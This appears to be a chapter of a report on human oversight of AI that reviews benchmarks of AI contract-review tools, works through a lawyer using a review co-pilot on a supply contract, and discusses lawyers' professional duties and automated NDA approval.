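Article 14 of the AI Act directs human oversight particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, which include accuracy and risk management. A provider therefore can't excuse an inaccurate hiring program by pointing out that the shop owner could have overridden it. This answers part of Green's objection, though an agency or company may still use the overseer as an excuse in public.

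The word "effectively" also gives the article more force than its critics sometimes acknowledge. Laux and Ruschemeier themselves argue that regulators should read the clause on automation bias as a duty to take measures that reduce the bias, not just to mention it. They want the harmonised standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, and they want both providers and deployers to be accountable. Most of those standards are unfinished, so the standards bodies could still include that research.

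*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on earlier work that lists four conditions a person must meet to oversee a system: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. In the hiring example, the shop manager must be able to change the result, have the information to judge it, be alert enough to use that information, and want a fair choice rather than a quick one. If he has 200 applications to approve in an hour, he fails the epistemic access condition, whatever his job title. The contractors who had AI do their grading seem to fail the condition of fitting intentions.

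These replies defend oversight that works, but Green argues that lawmakers and agencies assume it works without checking. Article 14 doesn't expressly require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch. Before selling a hiring program, a provider could still measure this by planting wrong rankings in recruiters' normal work. This would also solve much of the problem of proof that Laux and Ruschemeier describe. If the recruiters caught only one wrong ranking in ten, the provider would struggle to argue that people can effectively oversee its program.

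## How well AI and lawyers review contracts

Contract review means reading a proposed contract for one side to find terms that could harm that side and suggest changes. The EU AI Act's accuracy requirements normally don't cover AI tools that help a company's lawyers do this, so buyers have to rely on published tests.

Lawyers often work from a playbook, an organisation's written list of the contract terms it prefers, tolerates and refuses. They propose changes in a redline, which marks deletions and insertions on the original text. Suppose a manufacturer sends the shop owner a contract for a year's supply of lamps, and her lawyer reviews it with an AI tool.

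| Step | Example | How the lawyer can check the AI's work |
|---|---|---|
| Finding clauses | Clause 9 limits what the manufacturer must pay if something goes wrong | Read clause 9 |
| Comparing with the playbook | The limit is one month's payments, and the playbook requires twelve | Compare the two figures |
| Judging risk | A faulty lamp could start a fire that costs far more | Ask the owner how she uses and sells the lamps |
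| Proposing a redline | Replace "one month's" with "twelve months'" | Read the new clause and any others that refer to it |
| Noticing what is absent | Nothing requires the manufacturer to carry insurance | Read the whole contract |

The last step is the hardest to check. A lawyer can read a clause that the AI has found, but has nothing to look at when it reports that there is none. Searching for a keyword may not help. Vals AI's *Vals Legal AI Report*, a test of legal AI products from February 2025, includes a question about "most favoured nation" clauses, which promise a customer terms at least as good as anyone else's. The contract promised access to staff "no less favorable than what it provides any other customer", but never used the phrase "most favoured nation". Three of the four AI products missed the clause.

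*Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) cites an American case in which a missing clause led to a liability of $14.5 million, more than twenty times the fee for the work. The contract lacked a waiver of consequential damages, which are indirect losses such as lost profits.

### Precision and recall

Researchers usually report a reviewer's precision, which is the share of flagged problems that are real, and recall, which is the share of real problems that the reviewer flagged. If the lamp contract departs from the playbook in ten places, and the AI flags twelve places but only eight are real departures, its precision is about 67% and its recall is 80%.

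precision = 8 / 12 = 67%

recall = 8 / 10 = 80%

The lawyer has to spend time reading the four false alarms before she can dismiss them. The two missed departures are more dangerous, because a lawyer who reads only the clauses the AI flagged won't see them. But recall alone is a poor measure, since an AI that flags every clause has a recall of 100%.

Many studies combine the two figures into an F1 score, which is low if either of them is low:

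F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score here is 0.73. A lawyer choosing a tool should still look at both precision and recall, because F1 weights them equally and one may matter more to her.

### Finding clauses

Most tests of clause-finding use CUAD, a public collection of 510 commercial contracts that companies filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Law students with 70 to 100 hours of training marked 41 types of clause in the contracts, supervised by experienced lawyers. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 102 of these contracts. Each model answered 4,128 questions, such as whether a contract limits liability, by quoting the relevant text or replying "no related clause". The correct answer to 70% of the questions was "no related clause".

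The first column of figures below comes directly from the paper. The second is calculated from the paper's F1 score and a similar score that gives more weight to recall.

| Model | Replied "no related clause" when there was one | Quoted a clause when there was none | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0% | about 85% | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1% | about 49% | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3% | about 32% | 0.52 |
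| GPT-4.1 | 7% | about 20% | 0.64 |
| Qwen3 8B, compressed | 31% | about 6% | 0.48 |

Models that rarely missed a clause entirely also quoted irrelevant text more often. Gemma's rate of missing clauses entirely was 0%, which Liu and colleagues call impressive, but it achieved this by almost always quoting something.

GPT-4.1 had one of the best F1 scores, but its errors would still be hard to find. It replied "no related clause" about 2,400 times and was wrong in about 90 of those cases. A lawyer would have to check all 2,400 replies against the contracts to find the 90 errors. In about another 23% of the cases where a clause existed, GPT-4.1 quoted something but not all of the relevant text. For example, it could have quoted a limit on liability but left out the exception in the next sentence.

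Accuracy also varied by clause. GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model, scored around 0.9 for finding which law governs the contract, but close to zero for clauses on unlimited liability and on the notice required to stop an automatic renewal.

These models date from mid-2025, and GPT-4.1 is two major versions behind GPT-6.2 Astra. More recent models still make both kinds of error. *LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash on all 510 CUAD contracts. GPT-5.2 missed 12% of the clauses that were present and wrongly reported 12% of the absent ones as present. Gemini 3 Flash missed 5% but wrongly reported 19% of the absent ones as present.

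Yadav and Gurugubelli also checked the models' answers about the clauses they found. About half of the answers contained an error, most often about how widely a clause applied. GPT-5.2 made errors in 70% of answers about amounts and other numbers, 65% of those about rights and duties, and 30% of those about dates. The true rates may be lower, because an older AI model did the grading and failed any answer that left out an exception. Even so, a lawyer should read the clause itself and not just the AI's summary.

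*A Few Good Clauses* (Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 24 contracts that lawyers had labelled. Olava Extract came first. It belongs to Onit, the legal software company where the researchers work.

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Olava Extract | 81% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69% | 90% |

With so few contracts, the small gaps between the top three may be due to chance. The test also provides little evidence about absent clauses, because Onit chose contracts that appeared to contain at least 22 of the 26 items it was looking for.

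### Spotting flaws and judging risk

A model can find every clause in a contract and still miss a conflict between two of them. Roy Choudhury and colleagues tested this with a benchmark called CLAUSE. They used an AI to add flaws to contracts, such as omissions, ambiguous wording, and conflicts with another clause or with the law, producing more than 7,500 altered contracts. They then ran GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 on the benchmark.

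In the simplest task, the models had to decide whether a contract contained any flaw. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 96% of the CUAD contracts in which an omission created an internal conflict, but its precision was only 50%. This implies that it also flagged about 95% of the unaltered contracts, so it was no better than chance at telling the two apart. GPT-4o mini was right only 34% of the time, so far below chance that the test itself may have a problem. Some of the unaltered contracts probably also had real flaws, and the test would have counted flagging them as a false alarm.

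The models did even worse at explaining why a clause was unlawful. None identified the right law in more than 14% of cases. All four were small or already dated in November 2025, so these results are a poor guide to what the best models can do now.

LegalOn's *The Contract Review Benchmark* (2026) covers newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and describes their errors. The models often find a clause on the right subject without checking whether it meets the standard. For example, one rule required every work order to be signed and to incorporate the main contract's terms, and models accepted contracts that met only one of these conditions. They also tended to treat a confidentiality agreement as stating a purpose when it didn't.

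LegalOn, which sells contract review software, ranked its own product first in a comparison scored by an AI judge. The other models had to check a contract against all the rules at once, while LegalOn's product checked about 21 rules separately. Its lead may therefore come from splitting up the work, which any developer could do, rather than from its legal training.

Judging risk is harder still when nobody tells the model what to look for. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) presents a model for Japanese law. When asked to list the risks in a clause and suggest a revision, the model covered only 24% of the points raised in commentary by a committee of lawyers. It scored 83% when it wrote whole contracts from a list of agreed terms. The two scores measure different things, and the second comes from only six contracts, but the gap makes sense because a model drafting from a list is given what the contract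 must contain, whereas a reviewer has to think of what might be missing.

### Drafting clauses

A review co-pilot also has to write replacement text. In *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (September 2026), Narayanan and Singh had four models draft 22 types of clause for contracts with businesses, consumers and governments. The prompts targeted 34 ways a clause can fail, such as omitting a necessary exception or assuming the wrong country's law. AI judges scored each clause on nine qualities, from 1 (ready to use) to 5 (likely to be void or illegal, or to cause a lawsuit), and people checked about a tenth of the results.

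Each clause's final score was its worst score on any of the nine:

final score = max(s₁, s₂, …, s₉)

Suppose a clause limiting liability scores 1 on eight qualities but 4 on legal soundness, because it has no exception for fraud. Its average is 1.3, which looks excellent, but its final score is 4. This scoring method suits contracts because good grammar doesn't make up for a term that a court won't enforce.

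| Final score | Share of clauses |
|---|---|
| 1: ready to use | 23.9% |
| 2: generally safe | 16.8% |
| 3: ambiguous or risky | 36.3% |
| 4: problematic, perhaps unenforceable | 22.9% |
| 5: highly dangerous | under 0.1% |

About 59% of the clauses therefore had a defect serious enough to need a lawyer's attention. But using each clause's worst score magnifies the effect of the judges' mistakes. If they had a 5% chance of wrongly marking a sound clause down on each quality, independently of the others, about 37% of sound clauses would lose their top score.

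The study covered only cheap, lightweight models: GPT-5.4 Nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Qwen 3.5 Flash. The best, GPT-5.4 Nano, produced a usable clause 43% of the time, compared with 9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Their makers' larger models would probably do better, so a company that uses a small model to save money should test that model's drafts separately.

### AI compared with lawyers

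Companies that sell legal AI ran the best-known early comparisons. In 2018, LawGeex tested its own product against 20 experienced American lawyers on five confidentiality agreements. According to Above the Law's *Study Confirms* (2018), the AI was 94% accurate and the lawyers 85%. Confidentiality agreements are short and fairly standard, so the result is weak evidence of how the two compare on longer contracts.

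*Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2024) describes a harder test that Onit ran. Junior lawyers, outsourced reviewers and AI models checked ten procurement contracts against a playbook. The majority view of senior lawyers counted as the right answer.

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | Time per contract | Cost per contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
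| Junior lawyers | 88% | 85% | 56 minutes | $74 |
| Outsourced reviewers | 93% | 82% | 201 minutes | $37 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 84% | 91% | 5 minutes | $0.25 |

GPT-4 caught more problems than either group of people but raised more false alarms. It was much worse at pointing to the right passage, with a recall of 58%, compared with 54% for junior lawyers. The cost of using GPT-4 doesn't include a lawyer's time to check its answers.

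Eight law firms supplied the questions for the 2025 Vals report, and the lawyers who answered them didn't know they were taking part in a test. But at least one vendor was a customer of Vals AI, and vendors could withdraw their results before publication, as three did for some tasks. The published scores may therefore make legal AI products look better than they are.

On extracting information from documents, the lawyers scored 71% and the four AI products scored between 64% and 75%, too close to tell whether the lawyers or the best products did better. On redlining, the lawyers scored 80% and Vincent AI 54%. Harvey, the only other product tested on redlining, scored 65% in the report's results table but 59% in its text. The products often inserted the standard clause whole when the task required careful changes to the existing one. However, Vals AI tested the products' general assistants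 rather than their dedicated redlining features, and the task had only 20 questions.

A later test of drafting favoured AI slightly. LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) describes how LegalBenchmarks.ai compared 13 AI tools with lawyers on 30 tasks. Lawyers produced a reliable first draft 56.7% of the time. The best lawyer managed 70% and the best AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 73.3%, a difference of one task. Artificial Lawyer's *AI Tools Sometimes Better Than Human Lawyers* (2025) notes that the lawyers were experienced and that the tools included products from vendors such as GC AI and SimpleDocs.

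AI also outperformed lawyers in the second Vals report, from October 2025, but that report covered legal research, not contracts, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. Guha, Zhang and colleagues write in *There is no free benchmark* that little information exists on the performance of widely marketed legal AI tools.

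### What lawyers miss

Lawyers are an imperfect standard for measuring AI. In the Onit test, junior lawyers missed about 15% of the problems and outsourced reviewers missed 18%. The senior lawyers also disagreed among themselves, with a consistency score of 0.72, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.77 for the junior lawyers. Some of the junior lawyers' and AI's "errors" may therefore have matched the views of a minority of senior lawyers. The outsourced reviewers agreed with each other perfectly, so they must have missed the same problems, and a second outsourced reviewer would have caught nothing more.

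Long documents make omissions more likely. The hardest extraction question in the 2025 Vals report required 40 pieces of information from three credit agreements. The lawyers got 39% of them right, and the best AI product, CoCounsel, got 62%. On another question, the lawyers correctly answered that a party could end a contract if the other side broke it, but they left out that the other side sometimes had a period to fix the problem first. All four AI products mentioned this period.

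Errors also survive into signed contracts. *Analysis of over 3,000 contracts finds 60 percent had drafting errors* (Carolino, 2026) reports on a Spellbook study of contracts that public companies filed over two decades. Spellbook found drafting problems in 60% of them and rated 2.5% as high-risk, meaning that the error badly changed what the contract meant for at least one side. Spellbook sells AI for contract review, so it has an interest in finding errors. But if the figures are roughly right, comparing a lawyer's work with a contract assumed to be free of errors will hide some of what both lawyers and AI miss.

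### Lawyers working with AI

Almost all of this evidence comes from tests of either AI or lawyers working alone. A co-pilot combines the two, and as the experiments in other fields showed, we can't tell from their separate scores how well they will do together.

The best experiment on a contract task tested drafting. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) had 59 law students do four tasks each, two with GPT-4 and two without. One task was to draft a contract of up to two pages between a homeowner and a house painter. The researchers graded the work without knowing who had used AI. A University of Minnesota fund paid for the study.

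| Contract task | Without GPT-4 | With GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average grade (out of 4) | 3.00 | 3.24 |
| Average time | 70 minutes | 48 minutes |

Drafting the contract was the only one of the four tasks on which quality clearly improved, and weaker students gained most. This is evidence that GPT-4 helped the students, but the experiment didn't grade GPT-4's work alone, so we can't tell whether they improved on its draft. The students also knew what the contract had to contain, whereas a reviewer has to notice what the other side's draft omits.

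More recent trials have used better AI, but none clearly tests contract review. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) describes a trial with 127 law students and six legal tasks. OpenAI's o1-preview raised the quality of work on four of the tasks by roughly 10% to 28%, and Vincent AI's gains ranged from 8% to 15%. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues found that AI highlighting cut task time by 30% in a trial with 206 law students, but the documents were legal complaints. University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights* describes a trial with about 100 students that used legal memos.

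The test closest to contract review involved four lawyers who checked whether dataset licences allowed a given use. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that AI saved them a lot of time but that the researchers didn't measure any change in accuracy. The paper also describes a trial on debt collection cases, which it suggests may be the first trial on any legal task to show clear gains in both speed and accuracy.

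The Onit figures show why it would be worth testing lawyers and AI together. GPT-4 missed 9% of the problems, and junior lawyers missed 15.5%. A junior lawyer who read only the passages GPT-4 flagged could remove its false alarms, but she would miss at least the same 9%. If she also reviewed the whole contract herself, and her misses were unrelated to GPT-4's, together they would miss about 1.4% (0.155 × 0.09).

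In practice, they would probably miss more than that, because some problems are hard for both lawyers and AI, and a lawyer who has seen the AI's list may read the rest less carefully. A full review would also use up much of the time the AI was meant to save. To find out whether the extra reading is worth it, researchers would have to give lawyers contracts with known problems and compare lawyers working alone, lawyers who check only the AI's flags, and lawyers who check the flags and read the full contract.

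## A contract review co-pilot worked through on one agreement

Suppose the lamp manufacturer's contract has 40 clauses, and the shop will pay €4,000 a month under it. The owner's lawyer reviews it with a co-pilot that compares each clause with the owner's playbook. Ten clauses breach the playbook. The co-pilot flags nine clauses, eight of them correctly.

### From the document to a flag

Before the co-pilot starts its review, the lawyer should confirm the binding version of the contract and any amendments. In Legal Futures' *AI can interrogate your contracts* (2026), Catherine Carroll of iManage, which sells document management software, describes contracts that someone changed at the last minute and saved several times as "final". An AI agent has no way to tell which of those versions is binding.

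The co-pilot then splits the text into clauses, usually by number and heading. Ordinary software can check the split by rejoining the pieces and comparing the result with the original. But splitting also separates clauses that depend on each other. If clause 1 excludes deposits from "payments", a limit based on payments is lower than it looks. Anthropic's *Claude for the legal industry*, a 2026 product announcement, lists a connection to Definely's software, which looks up definitions, checks cross-references and shows how an edit affects the rest of an agreement.

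Next, the co-pilot sorts the clauses by subject and compares each with the matching playbook entry. If there is no playbook, the template in skills.sh's *contract-review* falls back on general commercial standards. Anthropic's *NDA Review*, a set of instructions for sorting confidentiality agreements (NDAs), has no default positions. If the playbook doesn't cover a term, the model has to ask the user for a position or pass the agreement to a human. Involving a person is safer, because otherwise a lawyer who sees no flag can't tell whether the clause met a playbook rule or the playbook had no rule for it.

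### One clause, three decisions

Clause 9 of the lamp contract reads: "The manufacturer's total liability may not exceed one month's payments under this agreement." The lawyer sees this screen:

| Part of the screen | Content |
|---|---|
| Flag | Clause 9 breaches the playbook |
| Source text | "may not exceed one month's payments" |
| Playbook | Prefer 24 months' payments, tolerate 12, refuse less |
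| Confidence | High: 47 of the last 50 flags in this band were right |
| Proposed redline | Replace "one month's" with "twelve months'" |
| Choices | Accept, edit or override, each with a short reason |

Software can confirm that the quoted words appear in the contract, so the lawyer doesn't have to search for them. She still has to check that no other clause changes their effect.

The confidence band is based on flags that lawyers have checked, not on the model's rating of its own work. Legal Futures' *SRA* reports that the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, had earlier warned them not to trust AI to "judge its own accuracy". The band covers only the flag and doesn't show how likely the redline is to be good wording.

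The redline changes as little of the text as possible. Anthropic's NDA instructions require this too, because the other side can read and accept a small change faster than a new clause. Under those instructions, the model should leave any fix that needs new drafting to the legal team.

The screen is the same in all three cases below until the lawyer makes her choice.

| | Accepted | Edited | Overridden |
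|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in the final text | Twelve months' payments | €48,000 | One month's payments |
| Her reason | "Meets the playbook" | "Early claims might count only the payments made so far" | "Owner accepted the low limit in return for free delivery" |
| Was the flag right? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did she use the redline? | Yes | In part | No |

When the lawyer accepts the redline, the limit rises from €4,000 to what looks like €48,000. But if a lamp starts a fire in the third month, the shop will have made only three payments, and the manufacturer could argue that it owes at most €12,000. In the second case, the lawyer notices that the co-pilot found the right problem but proposed a weak solution, and replaces the formula with a fixed sum.

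In the third case, the manufacturer has offered free delivery worth €4,800 a year in return for the low limit. The owner agreed to this by phone, so it appears in neither the contract nor the playbook. She gives up €44,000 of possible compensation. On average, she comes out ahead if the chance of a claim that large is below about 11% a year (4,800 / 44,000). The lawyer can advise her on that risk, but she makes the decision.

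The log needs separate fields for whether the flag was right and whether the lawyer used the redline. If it recorded only a rejection, the co-pilot might learn that a one-month limit is acceptable and stop flagging it in contracts that don't include free delivery.

### What the acceptance rate leaves out

Suppose the lawyer accepts the redlines for clause 9 and the seven other clauses that the co-pilot flagged correctly. She rejects the ninth flag, which is on clause 14. That clause lets the manufacturer raise prices in line with official inflation, and the co-pilot mistook this for a right to raise them at will.

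| | Breaches the playbook | Complies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 29 | 31 |
| Total | 10 | 30 | 40 |

Her acceptance rate is 89% (8 / 9) and all her decisions were correct, but two breaches remain in the contract because the co-pilot missed them. The rate would be 89% however many breaches the co-pilot missed, because it is calculated only from the nine flagged clauses.

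The acceptance rate can also fall without the co-pilot's flags becoming less accurate. If she keeps the low limit in clause 9 because of the free delivery, she accepts seven of nine suggestions, or 78%.

She can't catch the two missed breaches by overriding suggestions, because the co-pilot never showed her a suggestion about those clauses. In effect, it suggested leaving all 31 unflagged clauses as they were, but it gave her no quote to check or button to press. Better explanations and a more prominent override button wouldn't help either, since both apply only to clauses it flags.

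The two misses have different causes:

- Clause 27 renews the contract for another year unless the shop gives notice "within the period in Schedule 2". The schedule requires six months' notice, and the playbook allows two at most. The co-pilot read the clause without the schedule.
- Clause 36, headed "Customer relations", makes the shop pay the manufacturer's costs if a customer sues over a faulty lamp. The playbook refuses such promises, but the co-pilot took the clause to be about customer service and compared it with the wrong entry.

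The contract also has no clause requiring the manufacturer to carry insurance, although the playbook requires one. This omission isn't among the ten breaches because there is no clause to flag.

A company could easily overlook all three problems when it tests a co-pilot. Anthropic's *Claude for the legal industry*, a deployment guide with the same title as the announcement, recommends judging a pilot program by the time saved and by how often a lawyer keeps the draft without a meaningful rewrite. The lamp review would do very well on both measures. To find out what the co-pilot misses, the company would also have to test it on contracts that a lawyer has already reviewed in full.

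### Finding the breaches that nobody flagged

The lawyer could read the high-stakes clauses in full, go through a checklist of required terms, or read a random sample of the unflagged clauses. Each method finds different problems.

| Method | Six months' notice (clause 27) | Customers' claims (clause 36) | Missing insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading high-stakes clauses in full | Found, if she counts renewal as high-stakes and follows the reference | Missed, if she picks clauses by heading | Probably missed |
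| Checklist of required terms | Found | Missed | Found |
| Random sample of five unflagged clauses | 16% chance | 16% chance | Missed |

Reading clauses in full works best where one error could cost more than the whole contract is worth, but those clauses are hard to identify. If the lawyer chooses them by heading or by the co-pilot's labels, she will skip clause 36 for the same reason the co-pilot did.

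With a checklist, she has to write down where each required term appears. To fill in "notice needed to stop renewal", she opens Schedule 2, where she finds the six months. She can't fill in "insurance", so she learns that it's missing. But a checklist of required terms won't reveal a harmful term that nobody expected, such as the one in clause 36.

Sampling gives a single contract little protection. If she reads five of the 31 unflagged clauses at random, she has a 30% chance of finding at least one of the two breaches and a 2% chance of finding both. She would have to read 21 to have a 90% chance of finding at least one, so she might as well read all 31.

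Sampling is much more useful for measuring the co-pilot. If she reads five unflagged clauses in each of 40 similar contracts, she checks 200 clauses and can expect to find about 13 breaches. From that, she could estimate that between about 4% and 11% of unflagged clauses contain a breach, and decide whether the co-pilot is good enough for this kind of contract.

A designer can also make the co-pilot show what it found in the clauses it passes. For clause 27, the screen would have had to show the notice period, and a blank there would have revealed the miss. Anthropic's NDA instructions require a table of every check the agreement passed, with the playbook entry for each. However, a lawyer who has to confirm 31 passes will soon confirm them without reading, so it makes sense to do this only for terms that matter.

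### When the lawyer should read each clause

Reading a clause before seeing the co-pilot's comparison reduces anchoring but gives the lawyer less help, so the best order depends on the type of clause. In the table below, "after the tool" means she reads every clause of that type, flagged or not, with the comparison beside it.

| Type of clause | Clauses | When the lawyer reads | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
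| Liability, promises to cover losses, insurance | 5 | First | One miss can cost more than the contract is worth, and the right limit depends on the owner's business |
| Definitions and description of the lamps | 5 | First | They change the meaning of other clauses, and only the owner knows what she ordered |
| Price, payment and delivery | 6 | After the tool | The playbook sets figures that are quick to compare |
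| Length, renewal and ending | 4 | After the tool | The co-pilot can list the dates, but she has to follow the cross-references |
| Confidentiality and personal data | 4 | After the tool | The wording is long and fairly standard, so a list of differences saves time |
| Governing law and disputes | 2 | After the tool | The answer is short and easy to check |
| Notices, signatures and other standard wording | 14 | Samples | Errors are usually cheap, and the wording rarely changes |

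This plan catches the notice period in clause 27, and the checklist adds the missing insurance. But clause 36 is one of the 14 clauses that look standard, and if the lawyer samples four of them, she has only a 29% chance of picking it.

Suppose a standard clause takes one minute to read and any other clause takes three. Reading the whole contract takes 92 minutes, and sampling the standard clauses saves ten of them. For a contract from a new supplier, saving ten minutes doesn't justify the risk, so the lawyer should read all 14 standard clauses. When the manufacturer sends the same form next year, ordinary comparison software can show her which clauses have changed, and she can sample the rest. A legal department with 200 such contracts a year would save about 33 hours.

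The co-pilot should therefore save time on a first contract like this one mainly in comparing clauses and drafting redlines, not in reading. Some reported savings fit that. Docusign, which sells contract software, reports that its own lawyers save up to 15 minutes on an NDA and 30 to 60 minutes negotiating a longer master agreement. Anthropic's guide reports that redlining an agreement now takes its legal team minutes instead of hours. If the lamp lawyer finished in minutes, she could not have read all 40 clauses.

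Before signing off, the lawyer reads the clean text with all eight changes in place, because any two of them could conflict and there are 28 possible pairs. The sign-off should show, for each of the 40 clauses, whether she read it before seeing the co-pilot's result, after seeing it, or not at all. A single "approved" would suggest she had reviewed clauses she never opened.

### The lawyer's professional duties

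Lawyers have duties to their clients whatever tools they use. The American Bar Association applied these duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024). The opinion is advice, and each state sets its own binding rules. In England and Wales, solicitors must follow the Solicitors Regulation Authority's codes of conduct.

Competence includes understanding what a tool can and can't do. Under the American opinion, how much a lawyer has to check depends on the tool and the task. In its example, a lawyer who has AI summarise a large number of long contracts doesn't necessarily have to read them all if she has read a smaller set herself and found the tool's summaries of those accurate. That supports reading only a sample once a tool has passed such a test, but she would have little reason to do so with a co-pilot that misses a fifth of the breaches.

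The duty of supervision is especially relevant to unflagged clauses. The SRA's *Effective supervision* allows a supervisor to check only a small sample of low-risk, standardised work, but the sample should include work that the supervisee "does not ask them to look at". The SRA wrote this about people, but the same reasoning applies to a co-pilot because its flags direct the lawyer's attention to particular clauses.

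The guidance uses an invented case to show the damage an out-of-date template can do, and an out-of-date playbook could do the same damage faster. Six paralegals used the template to advise clients on leases, and nobody updated it when the housing developer changed its standard terms. The paralegals didn't know they had to read the leases too, and the partner in charge checked their work only when they asked her a question. The error went unnoticed for more than five years, and the firm had to pay a £15,000 fine.

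Confidentiality matters as soon as the lawyer uploads the contract, which may contain the manufacturer's secrets as well as the shop's. The SRA's *Misuse of AI* (2026), a warning notice of 17 August, tells solicitors to enter client information only where suitable contractual, technical and organisational safeguards protect it. They should make sure the provider doesn't train models on the data without authorisation or keep it longer than necessary. Paying for a tool doesn't guarantee any of this. Under the American opinion, a lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that learns from it, and a standard line in the engagement letter isn't enough.

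The SRA's notice notes that AI has no legal personality, so solicitors are responsible for their work however they prepare it. A lawyer who missed clause 36 couldn't defend herself by showing that the co-pilot hadn't flagged it. The SRA's *Agentic AI in legal services* relays advice that the accountable person needs enough information to do the job, such as data logs. A log with nine entries for 40 clauses would probably not be enough.

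Recent sanctions show that courts and regulators enforce these duties, but nearly all known cases concern court filings. In Ayinde (2025), after false citations reached the court, a solicitor and a barrister faced an application for wasted costs, and the court referred both to their regulators. According to Chambers, the law firm Pinsent Masons gave a court references that AI had invented, then used AI to write a letter of explanation that was also wrong. The firm reported itself to the SRA. The Law Gazette counts 42 reports of AI misuse to the SRA between July 2025 and July 2026, including some about false citations, supervision and confidentiality.

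The lack of similar cases about contracts doesn't show that contract review is safer. In court, a judge or the other side can look up a citation within days and find that the case doesn't exist. Nobody has the same reason to check a signed contract. The manufacturer has no reason to point out clause 36, so the shop may discover it only when a customer sues. If the owner then complains, she will probably bring a negligence claim against her lawyer, and many such claims settle privately.

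### Contract products in late 2026

Most makers describe products that work much like the one in the example. Workday's *Agentic Contract Review and Redlining Is Here* describes an agent that explains why it flagged a clause and how its edit fits the playbook. Anthropic's legal tools mark edits as tracked changes inside Microsoft Word and give reasons for them. In May 2026, Docusign announced agents that check agreements against a company's standards, suggest edits and prepare documents for approval. Docusign's *Turning Contracts Into the Engine of Business* (2026) gives July as the start of their US release.

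Law firms also build their own co-pilots. LawFuel's *Shoosmiths Launches Microsoft-linked AI Contract Review Platform* (2026) describes Project Apollo, which the British firm Shoosmiths developed over a year with support from Microsoft. The tool compares drafts with the firm's playbooks, flags differences and shows its reasoning. Senior lawyers still sign off the results. Shoosmiths hopes junior lawyers will learn from the explanations, but those who mostly read explanations may get less practice at finding problems themselves, which could lead to the loss of skill that Bainbridge feared.

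Dynamic Business' *Tech Tuesday*, a November 2026 guide to 49 contract tools, reports that other AI platforms can now approve compliant agreements with no human involvement. It recommends LawGeex for companies that approve large numbers of routine agreements.

Anthropic's NDA instructions sort agreements into green, yellow and red. Yellow means that a lawyer should look at particular terms, and red means stop. A green agreement can go to signature without a lawyer's review, but only if a lawyer has reviewed the playbook positions behind it. If the user isn't a lawyer, the model must ask whether they have discussed the agreement with one, and can't continue without a clear yes. A salesperson in a hurry can say yes without having done so. Anthropic's product page, *Legal*, advises that licensed attorneys should review all outputs, which is not fully consistent with letting green agreements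 skip that review.

A person still signs a green NDA, so someone makes a final decision, but that person may not be able to judge the terms.

### Approval without a lawyer

Docusign's *Legal as the Architect of AI-Driven Agreement Workflows* (2026) argues that businesspeople should be able to complete routine contracts themselves. Lawyers would write the rules, decide which cases need a human and keep a record of who did what, rather than review every agreement. Docusign claims that 78% of agreements need no legal intervention, but it doesn't explain how it got this figure or say whether anyone later checked those agreements for missed problems. Docusign sells the software, though it accepts that human judgement is essential for high-stakes contracts written for one deal.

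There are good arguments for this approach. A company can normally sign a commercial contract without consulting a lawyer, so the realistic alternative to a green light may be no review at all. Lawyers also miss problems, especially if they skim many NDAs in a week. Under the SRA's guidance, a lawyer can direct some work through a standard process, provided that staff pass on anything unusual and someone checks the results.

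The main argument against it is that a green light means only that the co-pilot flagged nothing, so a whole agreement then has the same problem as the 31 unflagged clauses.

Suppose a company receives 1,000 NDAs a year, and 100 of them breach its playbook in one place. The co-pilot misses 20% of the breaches, as it did in the lamp contract, and wrongly flags 5% of the 900 clean agreements. It gives a green light to 875 agreements, 20 of which contain a breach. If a lawyer who costs €150 an hour spent 15 minutes on each of the 875, the review would take about 219 hours and cost about €33,000. Even if she caught all 20 breaches, each would cost more than €1,600 to find.

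Whether to skip the lawyer therefore depends mainly on what a missed breach costs. A confidentiality duty that lasts five years instead of three may never cost the company anything. But an agreement labelled "NDA" can also contain a promise not to deal with competitors, which could cost far more than €1,600. Anthropic instructs the model to send any agreement with duties beyond confidentiality to a lawyer. This removes much of the risk as long as the model recognises those duties, but the co-pilot failed to do so with clause 36.

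An agreement with more breaches is more likely to reach a lawyer. The lamp contract, with ten, would almost certainly get at least one flag, while an agreement with a single breach goes unflagged one time in five. The agreements that wrongly skip review will therefore mostly look clean, and nobody will have an obvious reason to reopen them. If the playbook is wrong, the error will affect every agreement until somebody notices, as in the SRA's invented case.

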